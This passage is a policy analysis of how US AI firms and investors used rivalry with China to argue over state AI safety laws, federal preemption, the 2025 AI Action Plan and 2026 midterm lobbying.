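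Chan himself describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but its aim is to make advanced chips without foreign help. Chinese manufacturers hope to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) to 100,000 within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though it is probably years from commercial use. China has ordinary economic and military reasons to want its own chips, and American controls gave it another. But making those chips at home would also remove the main obstacle to a Chinese AGI programme, if leaders later decided to start one.

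Some of those who warn of a race concede that China has yet to decide to join it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI". His warning was a forecast, as the missile gap was, whereas Altman had told officials in 2017 that a Chinese project already existed. Such forecasts can come true late, as the forecast of a large Soviet missile force did.

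## The fights over state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written the main American rules for the largest models. Opponents have used China as an argument against those rules. The first big fight was over California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later.

### SB 1047 and its opponents

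State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, send their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The early August version also required an outside auditor and set fines of 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

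Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). All of these companies had the same Chinese rivals, so competition with China alone cannot explain which side they took.

Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. Other opponents made the same prediction, though Fortune (2024) lists it after complaints that the bill was vague, made developers liable for what their customers did, and would hurt start-ups.

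The firm was more careful in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and cited a *New York Times* article from the week before. This was a reasonable claim about capability. The firm mentioned China in only one of its seven detailed objections, when it warned that developers might leave California for other states and countries, "including China". But its examples of companies that had left or expanded elsewhere were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had gone to places like North Carolina and Texas, a loss to California but not to the United States.

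The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a large stake in the outcome. It said these investments gave it "keen insight" into the technology, which is probably true. Its knowledge of start-up costs deserves more weight than its views on China.

OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its letter against the bill, arguing that clear federal rules would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". The argument was about who should regulate AI, and OpenAI said it supported federal regulation. Its main objections were that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California.

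### Newsom's veto message

China does not appear in the veto message. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

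Like the bill's opponents, Newsom wanted the state to regulate uses of AI more than the models themselves. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. His worry about small models was almost the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's, which was that the bill would cover too many of them.

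Newsom may have had reasons for his veto that he did not state. Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely (*Lies and deception*). Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation had also urged a veto, warning that the bill would harm the American AI industry. Fear of China may have influenced some of the people who influenced Newsom. He did say that the bill might curtail innovation, but he could have worried about that even without Chinese competitors.

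### The ten-year moratorium

The next year, the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop every state from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. Abiri notes that the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate. That May he held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". At a later event in Washington, he argued that beating China had to come before regulating AI safety, because the values of whichever nation won "will dominate AI", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. His argument explains why a Chinese victory would be bad, but not how a safety law in California would bring one about.

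At the same event Navrina Singh, whose company, Credo AI, sells tools for AI governance, argued that America would fail to beat China if businesses and consumers did not trust America's safety framework. Credo AI would gain from such a framework, much as Andreessen Horowitz would gain from the lack of one. Axios called the race with China an "all-purpose card" that could support almost any position.

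On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, his side could not win a simple majority despite making the China argument prominently. Attaching the word China to the proposal did not get it done, contrary to what Samm Sacks called an "open secret". The moratorium's opponents wanted very different state laws, on subjects from child safety to musicians' voices, and few had any reason to think those laws would help China.

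### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, to help him find a better approach. Wiener then wrote a milder bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require a shutdown switch or an outside auditor.

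OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption in March 2025, then wrote to Newsom in August while the bill was before the legislature. OpenAI (2025) argued that Chinese AI companies "aren't likely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if a patchwork of such laws slowed their American competitors. The first claim is plausible, since California would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou, but the second depends on how much the laws would slow American companies. OpenAI wanted California to treat companies as compliant if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the European Union's code of practice, as OpenAI had done.

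Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. This is some evidence that the companies' lobbying worked. The companies did not stop regulation, but the laws that passed required little that the leading companies were not already doing.

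### Preemption by executive order and by statute

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November 2025, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to block state AI laws. President Trump acted first, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

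The executive order cannot repeal state laws, and neither can the two federal documents that followed it. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update, the framework said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

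After xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Illinois had passed its own bill on frontier models, SB 315.

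In Congress, proposals to ban state AI rules without replacing them gave way to proposals to replace them with a federal safety law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on 4 June 2026 that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock judged it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

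The sponsors narrowed the proposed preemption in their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill as targets. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive.

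By the end of November 2026 Congress had passed none of this. Democrats take control of the House in January, and many new members want stronger rules. But Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could veto such rules. Londono sees this as a chance for light regulation.

### What a safety law costs a large developer

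A state law can help China only if it slows American companies enough to matter. Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor OpenAI estimated the dollar cost of compliance in their 2024 letters, though Andreessen Horowitz called the requirements "expensive and burdensome". In 2025 OpenAI told Newsom that large firms "can absorb those costs" but small ones often cannot.

Complying with a law like SB 53 might cost a company $100 million a year, on a deliberately high guess of 100 full-time compliance staff at $500,000 each and another $50 million for testing and outside advice. The FRONTIER Act's top tier begins at $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so compliance would take 3 percent of the AI development budget of the smallest company in that tier. For Microsoft, which spent about $80 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, the share would be about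 0.13 percent.

A share of spending can be turned into a delay. In its letter, Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If compliance takes a share *s* of the money that would otherwise have bought computing power, and computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, then:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

With *s* at 3 percent and *g* at 4.1, the company trains each model about eight days later than it otherwise would. For a company that spends as much as Microsoft, the delay is about eight hours. These delays do not add up from year to year, because a constant share of the budget produces a constant delay. If computing power only doubled each year, the eight-day delay would be about sixteen days.

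| Company's yearly spending | Share taken by $100 million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | 0.13% | 8 hours |
| $3.3 billion | 3% | 8 days |
| $333 million | 30% | 3 months |

A delay of a few days would hardly change the American lead, even if that lead is only months, as Abiri's figures suggest. The actual cost is also likely to be lower than $100 million, because the leading companies already write safety frameworks and test their models.

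Besides costing money, a law can slow a company down by taking engineers away from improving models to write reports, and lawyers who fear a lawsuit may hold back a release. Requiring companies to wait for permission would delay them far more than requiring them to publish documents, and SB 53 does not require permission. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to doing so, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days after a fuller finding. In such a case, the national standard could delay an American company much longer than the state laws it replaced.

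Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, and a review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. This finding supports the view that SB 53 does little harm to American companies, but it is weak evidence that the law helps them.

### Fifty rules, small firms and open models

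The companies' better argument is about the combined effect of many state laws. OpenAI counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. If ten states passed laws so incompatible that each cost another $100 million a year, the smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would lose 30 percent of its budget and about three months, which could matter in a close race. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project made this argument when he said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

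So far the laws on frontier models have not diverged in this way. CSIS found the same four requirements recurring across American and foreign legislation, including a written safety framework, and a company can reuse most of its compliance work from one state to the next. Laws on hiring, chatbots or children's safety differ more. Obernolte and Trahan add, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines", which is a good reason for a federal law even if complying with state laws is cheap. But a strict federal law would solve the patchwork problem as well as a lenient one would. The argument therefore supports the FRONTIER Act much better than it supported the moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them.

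Fixed costs are a bigger risk for small firms. For a company spending $333 million a year, the same $100 million would be 30 percent of its budget. Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would soon catch start-ups, since many, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over that sum. It also said the bill would cover people who modified a large model, whatever they spent. Later drafters largely met this objection by exempting smaller companies. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's second tier applies only to companies with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years.

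China matters most in the argument about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Andreessen Horowitz read SB 1047 as requiring developers to be able to do so anyway, while Wiener said the duty covered only models within the developer's control. A cautious company might have withheld its weights, and programmers around the world who wanted a free model might then have built on Chinese ones, a loss that compliance budgets would not include.

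The firm had some evidence that companies react this way. Meta had just announced that it would withhold a new model from the European Union, citing the EU's regulations. A company cannot easily keep a downloadable model out of California alone, so a strict state law might affect the model's release everywhere. SB 53 gives companies much less reason to withhold models, because it has no shutdown requirement.

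## Company submissions to the 2025 AI Action Plan

OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption in March 2025, in response to a public request for ideas. Several other AI companies responded within days of one another. Although the companies had the same Chinese rivals, they used China as an argument in quite different ways.

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan on 23 January. Two weeks later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on "priority actions" for it by 15 March (Federal Register, 2025). *Comments Received in Response to*, NITRD's official page for the replies, describes the plan as a way to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and avoid unnecessary burdens. A company that wrote about beating China was therefore partly repeating the government's own framing.

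The official total is 10,068 comments, more than the early count in Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments* (2025). American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* identified recurring themes, including export controls, safety and intellectual property. Just Security compared the positions of companies, think tanks and civil society groups. These sources don't count how many comments mention China, so they can't show whether companies relied on arguments about China more than other commenters did.

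### Five submissions compared

OpenAI (2025) submitted 15 pages and Anthropic (2025) submitted 10. Google's 12-page submission is titled *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), a post by three Andreessen Horowitz staff members, summarises the firm's requests. Meta gave its submission to the technology newsletter Platformer, which quoted from it in *America crafts an AI action plan*. The counts below include "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party).

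| Company | References to China | Claims about China | Evidence offered | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36 | Capability, misuse, a hint of an AGI race, weak safeguards at DeepSeek | DeepSeek's R1 model and a link to a security test | Preemption, fair use, data centres, government adoption, chip controls |
| Anthropic | 6 | Capability, weak safeguards at DeepSeek | Its own tests of R1 | Chip controls, laboratory security, government testing, energy |
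| Google | 2 | Growth in Chinese-held patents | Patent counts | Energy, preemption, fair use, lighter export controls |
| Meta, quoted by Platformer | At least 2 | Capability, misuse | The example of DeepSeek | No export controls on open models, fair use |
| Andreessen Horowitz, summarised by Ramaswamy and colleagues | 4 | Capability | R1 and Chinese training of data labellers | Federal rules in place of state ones, fair use, public computing resources |

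Trade associations asked for many of the same things. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, wanted more government use of AI, more research funding and trade policies to keep American businesses competitive. Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tighter export controls.

None of the five companies says in these documents that China ignores AI safety or would refuse to slow down if the United States did. Abiri quotes OpenAI and Google as examples of the same rhetoric, because Google also wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. But Google mentioned China only when discussing patents, whereas OpenAI cited it in support of every proposal it made.

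### How OpenAI tied China to its requests

In the first paragraph of its submission, OpenAI said that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but this was not a deadline for AGI. Because OpenAI put the two claims in one sentence, an official could think that China had set a 2030 deadline for AGI.

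OpenAI then listed four strategic advantages that China had. One was an authoritarian state's ability to marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly. Another was the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, which OpenAI expected China to use to pressure other countries into adopting Chinese AI. The other two were American state laws and Western copyright rules, both of which OpenAI wanted its own government to change.

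OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they volunteered to share information with the federal government and let it test their models. Its example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. OpenAI argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It did not mention any AI rules that Chinese developers have to follow at home. The former officials' letter of 2021 similarly left out China's crackdown on its own technology companies.

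On data centres, OpenAI wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested, and that if the United States did not act fast "the funds will flow to projects backed and shaped by the CCP". It gave no source for this. American investors could also have put the money into data centres in Europe or the Gulf, or into something other than AI. OpenAI asked for tax credits and loans, government commitments to buy computing capacity, faster approval of power lines, and special zones where builders might get a national security waiver from environmental review.

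In its covering letter, OpenAI cited China's "ambitious targets" for using AI in its administration and armed forces as a reason for the American government to use more AI. Its best argument, which had nothing to do with China, was that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. OpenAI suggested a faster route, possibly for American companies with their own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. That criterion would easily have admitted OpenAI but excluded a smaller company that built its product on someone else's model.

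OpenAI's export proposals depended on China much more directly. The company wanted to keep advanced chips from China, ban Huawei's chips in allied countries' data centres, and let many more countries buy American AI freely. It described the potential market as "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies".

### Copyright and the end of the race

OpenAI's most dramatic claim was about copyright. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission, and courts were deciding whether it covered training AI models. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data and American companies lose fair use.

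The argument has three steps, each weaker than the last. First, Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever American law says. OpenAI had "little doubt" of this, and it is plausible, but the reason OpenAI gave was that the Chinese state supports important industries, which is a separate matter from how it treats copyright. Second, American companies that could not do the same would be at a disadvantage. That follows if the data improves their models. Third, the disadvantage would be large enough to decide the contest. OpenAI offered no estimate to support this.

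If losing fair use means paying for licences, the resulting delay can be roughly estimated. Suppose licences took a tenth of the money a company would otherwise spend on computing power, an invented figure that OpenAI might think too low. With the 4.1-fold yearly growth in computing power that Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024, the formula used above for safety laws gives a delay of about four weeks. The delay would be far longer if companies had to get consent from every rights holder, because no company could negotiate with millions of authors. Google raised this problem without mentioning China when it complained of "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations".

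Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose if OpenAI had to pay for data. Its writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic and that he co-hosts a podcast at the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. More than 400 Hollywood figures, who would also gain from licence fees, told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licences as other industries do. Creators would then still collect fees from American companies, which answers OpenAI's further point that strict rules would do little for creators because Chinese companies would use their work anyway.

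OpenAI also argued that its models put works to a new use, in legal terms, because they learn patterns from the works without reproducing them for the public. A judge could rule on this argument without taking a view on China. The reference to China was meant for officials, who might weigh in on the lawsuits or press other countries to relax their rules, as OpenAI asked.

### What OpenAI said about DeepSeek

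DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, less than two months before the deadline for submissions. OpenAI's submission mentioned the company eight times. OpenAI was fairly measured about R1's abilities, judging the model "at best on par with several US models", and concluded that America still led but by a narrowing margin. Abiri's figures for the gap between American and Chinese systems support this conclusion.

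OpenAI's description of DeepSeek itself is much harder to support. OpenAI called the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and said that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. The paragraph making these claims has one link, to an assessment on the website of the American network equipment maker Cisco of security risks in reasoning models from DeepSeek and other companies. Such a test can show how readily a model answers harmful requests, but not who funds or controls the company that made it.

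The warning about compulsion rests on Chinese law, and a government agency choosing software for a power grid would be sensible to take it seriously. But the warning applies to every Chinese company and concerns what the state could do. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek must hand over user data on demand, which is a legal duty, and that it uses the data to train systems "for the CCP's use", a factual claim for which OpenAI offered no evidence. The privacy risk does not extend to everyone who uses R1, because the model's weights are free to download and a business that runs it on its own computers need not send DeepSeek anything.

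OpenAI came closest to the recklessness claim when it wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property. It attributed this to the Communist Party, which it said regarded the violation of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw". Cisco's test could support the claim about the models' behavior. OpenAI's explanation is a guess about motive, and an odd one, since identity fraud has little to do with American intellectual property and can also hurt Chinese citizens. A small company might release a model with weak safeguards without any instruction from the Party, because it was in a hurry or had spent its limited budget on capability.

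### Anthropic's use of the same rival

Anthropic also cited weak safeguards in R1, with more worrying evidence. In Anthropic's early tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and its submission gave no figures, so outsiders could not compare R1 with American models. Together with Cisco's work, these tests are still the best evidence in any of the submissions that a Chinese developer had been careless.

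Anthropic said that DeepSeek's R1 did not itself have dangerous capabilities. In the same section, it reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of biological weapons development. Although R1 had weaker safeguards, Claude's capabilities gave Anthropic more reason to worry. Anthropic cited both models to argue that the government should be able to test powerful models quickly, "foreign or domestic". It also asked for regulation that would require companies like itself to test their models if evidence showed serious risks. OpenAI, by contrast, cited DeepSeek in asking for relief from regulation.

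China was essential to Anthropic's requests on chips. It wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits. The H20 was worse than the best chips for initial training but very good at generating text, which had become an important part of training reasoning models. Anthropic also wanted:

- agreements against smuggling with high-risk countries before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips;
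- a lower limit on orders that needed no review, which then allowed some countries to buy up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, at a time;
- more money for the agency that enforces export controls.

Anthropic makes no chips, so these limits would do it little harm and would hold back some of its competitors. It claimed that existing controls had "effectively constrained" rival states, though DeepSeek had released R1 only six weeks before. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that R1 discredits the controls because DeepSeek had either managed without the restricted chips or obtained them illegally. This argument overlooks the possibility that controls slow Chinese companies down without stopping them. Anthropic needed to show only that, but it did not.

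Platformer suspected that Anthropic was presenting its worries about AI risk as national security concerns because the administration would not listen to them otherwise. Vice President Vance had said in Paris the month before that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". If Platformer is right, a company can emphasise China to promote caution as well as to make a profit. The word "safety" hardly appears in the other submissions either. OpenAI used it three times, once in the name of a government institute, and Google used it once.

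### Patents, open models and start-ups

Google's submission mentions China twice, both times to support a narrow request to keep a procedure that lets companies challenge patents granted in error. It noted that US patents granted to China had grown by more than 30 percent in a year, a figure that covers all patents, not only those on AI. Google would benefit from the procedure whoever held the patents. Its main evidence of errors, a 2013 study that put the error rate for software-related patents at nearly 40 percent, did not depend on the owner's nationality.

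Meta, which gave away its open-weight models, feared that the government might restrict exports of such models. It wrote that these controls would let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds" and would spread authoritarian values. The reference to China directly addressed the main reason for restricting open models, which was to keep them from rivals such as China. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention Chinese researchers' use of its Llama model for military applications. An official considering Meta's request needed to weigh such military use against the benefit of foreign developers building on American models.

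Meta also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data was fair use. Zuckerberg was still making a similar case in August 2026, writing that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones in training data and that policy should reduce the barriers (Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026)).

Andreessen Horowitz drew a stronger lesson from R1. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that it showed how "failing to prioritize competitiveness" might slow American AI and let others catch up. R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models, but not that American rules had slowed anyone down. A Chinese company might have caught up just as fast if the American industry had been unregulated. Most of the firm's summary is instead about competition between the start-ups it invests in and large American companies that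 can afford more lawyers.

Three days later, the firm's *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (Perault, 2025) cited China's "significant investments" as a reason for public spending on a national institute that would give start-ups and researchers access to computing power. The firm was thus using China to argue for both less regulation of its companies and more public support for them.

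### Which requests needed China

Google asked for preemption of state AI laws, fair use, faster energy permits and more government use of AI, and argued for each without relying on China. This suggests that China was not essential to other companies' requests for the same policies. Google's reason for preemption, for example, was that conflicting state laws would slow development, which would be equally true if China had no AI industry.

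Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted much the same energy policy, but only OpenAI used China to justify it. Google said that a shortage of new power was the main limit on building data centres. OpenAI said that without fast action, investment would go to Chinese-backed projects. Anthropic, which wanted 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, warned that American developers might move to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, and the articles it cited were about the Middle East.

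This comparison shows that a request could be justified without citing China, but not whether China made it more urgent. A government might accept slow permits if nobody else were building data centres, but object to them if a rival were. Platformer noted that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before most people had heard of the company. New evidence can strengthen an old request, but DeepSeek's R1 model was not evidence about how American courts should interpret copyright law.

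### What the Action Plan adopted

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. The cover carried the words "Winning the Race", according to Phenomenal World. In the plan's first line, quoted by Transformer, the administration described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In the introduction, which Ernest Chiang reproduces on his website, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio declared the race "America's to win".

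The table compares the companies' main requests with the plan's contents. It uses summaries from Transformer and from *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The third column shows whether the case for each request depends on China.

| Request | Companies | Needs China? | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | No | Partly adopted: funding would take account of a state's AI climate |
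| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | No | No measure among those listed |
| Faster building of data centres and power supply | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | No | Adopted |
| More government use of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | No | Adopted |
| Support for open models | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly | Adopted |
| Government evaluation of models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | No | Adopted |
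| Controls on the H20 chip | Anthropic | Yes | Blocked sales, then allowed them again |

Companies that invoked China did not always get what they wanted. OpenAI had said that the race with China depended on copyright, but the plan lists no measures on it, perhaps because the courts were already dealing with it. The request to restrict H20 sales to China relied on the China argument more than any other. The administration granted it for a few months, then reversed itself after Nvidia lobbied for sales to resume. In March, no major technology company had suggested giving China access to leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World.

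The administration also had its own reasons for some measures that companies had tied to China. In the plan's section on open models, quoted in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, the administration first says that start-ups can use such models flexibly and that businesses with sensitive data often cannot send it to an outside provider, whereas Meta's submission had put the race with China first.

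The plan could not preempt state laws, which was what the companies most wanted in that area. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress, so the administration could only use federal money to pressure the states.

### Agreement and influence

In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the plan and said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, likewise found in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* that the plan "aligns closely" with the priorities in its own comments. The government received more than 10,000 comments and the plan covered subjects ranging from deepfakes to chip factories, so many organisations could find something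 they had asked for.

The administration may also have influenced the submissions. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the administration had asked in its request for comments how to avoid burdensome rules, so companies could see what it wanted to hear. OpenAI began its submission with a quotation from Trump's order about American dominance, then praised Vance's speech in Paris. General agreement between the submissions and the plan is much weaker evidence of company influence than the adoption of a measure that the administration had not previously favoured, in a form that only one company had proposed.

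Some companies could also reach policymakers more directly. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (February 2026) reported that senior officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called the firm first when considering policies that might affect technology companies' plans for AI. They called its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, one of the three people who had written the summary of the firm's submission.

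## Paid influencers, super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

The companies made their argument about China to officials in submissions to the White House. From August 2025, some of the same investors and executives also paid to promote it to voters, mainly through a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.

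### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future started with about $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and a single national AI standard, and it supports candidates of both parties through separate committees.

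In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised just over $75 million. The affiliates probably account for much of the difference.

One affiliate is Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It had about $50 million in cash by the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group told politicians that more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters had signed up. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect the names, about a dollar each. The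 advertisements asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home.

Someone who entered an email address to beat China did not endorse blocking state AI laws by doing so. Even a supporter of strict regulation could agree with one of the advertisements, which read "Congress must act now". A member of Congress who heard that there were half a million supporters would therefore have learned very little about what those people wanted.

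Some election advertising did not mention AI. Before the March primary in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate. It praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but not AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. The promise to defeat China may have appealed to Republican primary voters, but so may the rest of the advertisement.

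### Payments to influencers

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that Build American AI was behind a campaign paying social media influencers. One phase promoted AI and another stoked fear of China. Influencers received offers of $5,000 and a sample script, and Lorenz found no disclosure to viewers. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes the resulting videos as casting China as a technological threat.

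The sample script was about Americans losing data and jobs, so its claims concerned misuse and economic competition, not Chinese recklessness with AI. A viewer worried about China might still become less willing to support AI safety rules in the US.

A later investigation suggests that paid posts about AI were common. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November by a group critical of the AI industry, traced links in X posts to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. It found at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid. The evidence for payment is indirect and comes mostly from the route the links took and the firm's old terms of business. Only one of the posts both disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban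 Legend declined to comment.

Several of these campaigns defended sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. One promoted article presented such sales as a way to secure American dominance, which shows how flexible appeals to that goal had become. Model Republic did not show who had paid for the campaigns, so they are not evidence that Build American AI contradicted itself.

In Chinese state media, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presented Lorenz's findings as proof that Americans were exaggerating a Chinese AI threat. Beijing has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and one paid campaign cannot show that every American warning about China is insincere.

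### The claim that China drives opposition to data centres

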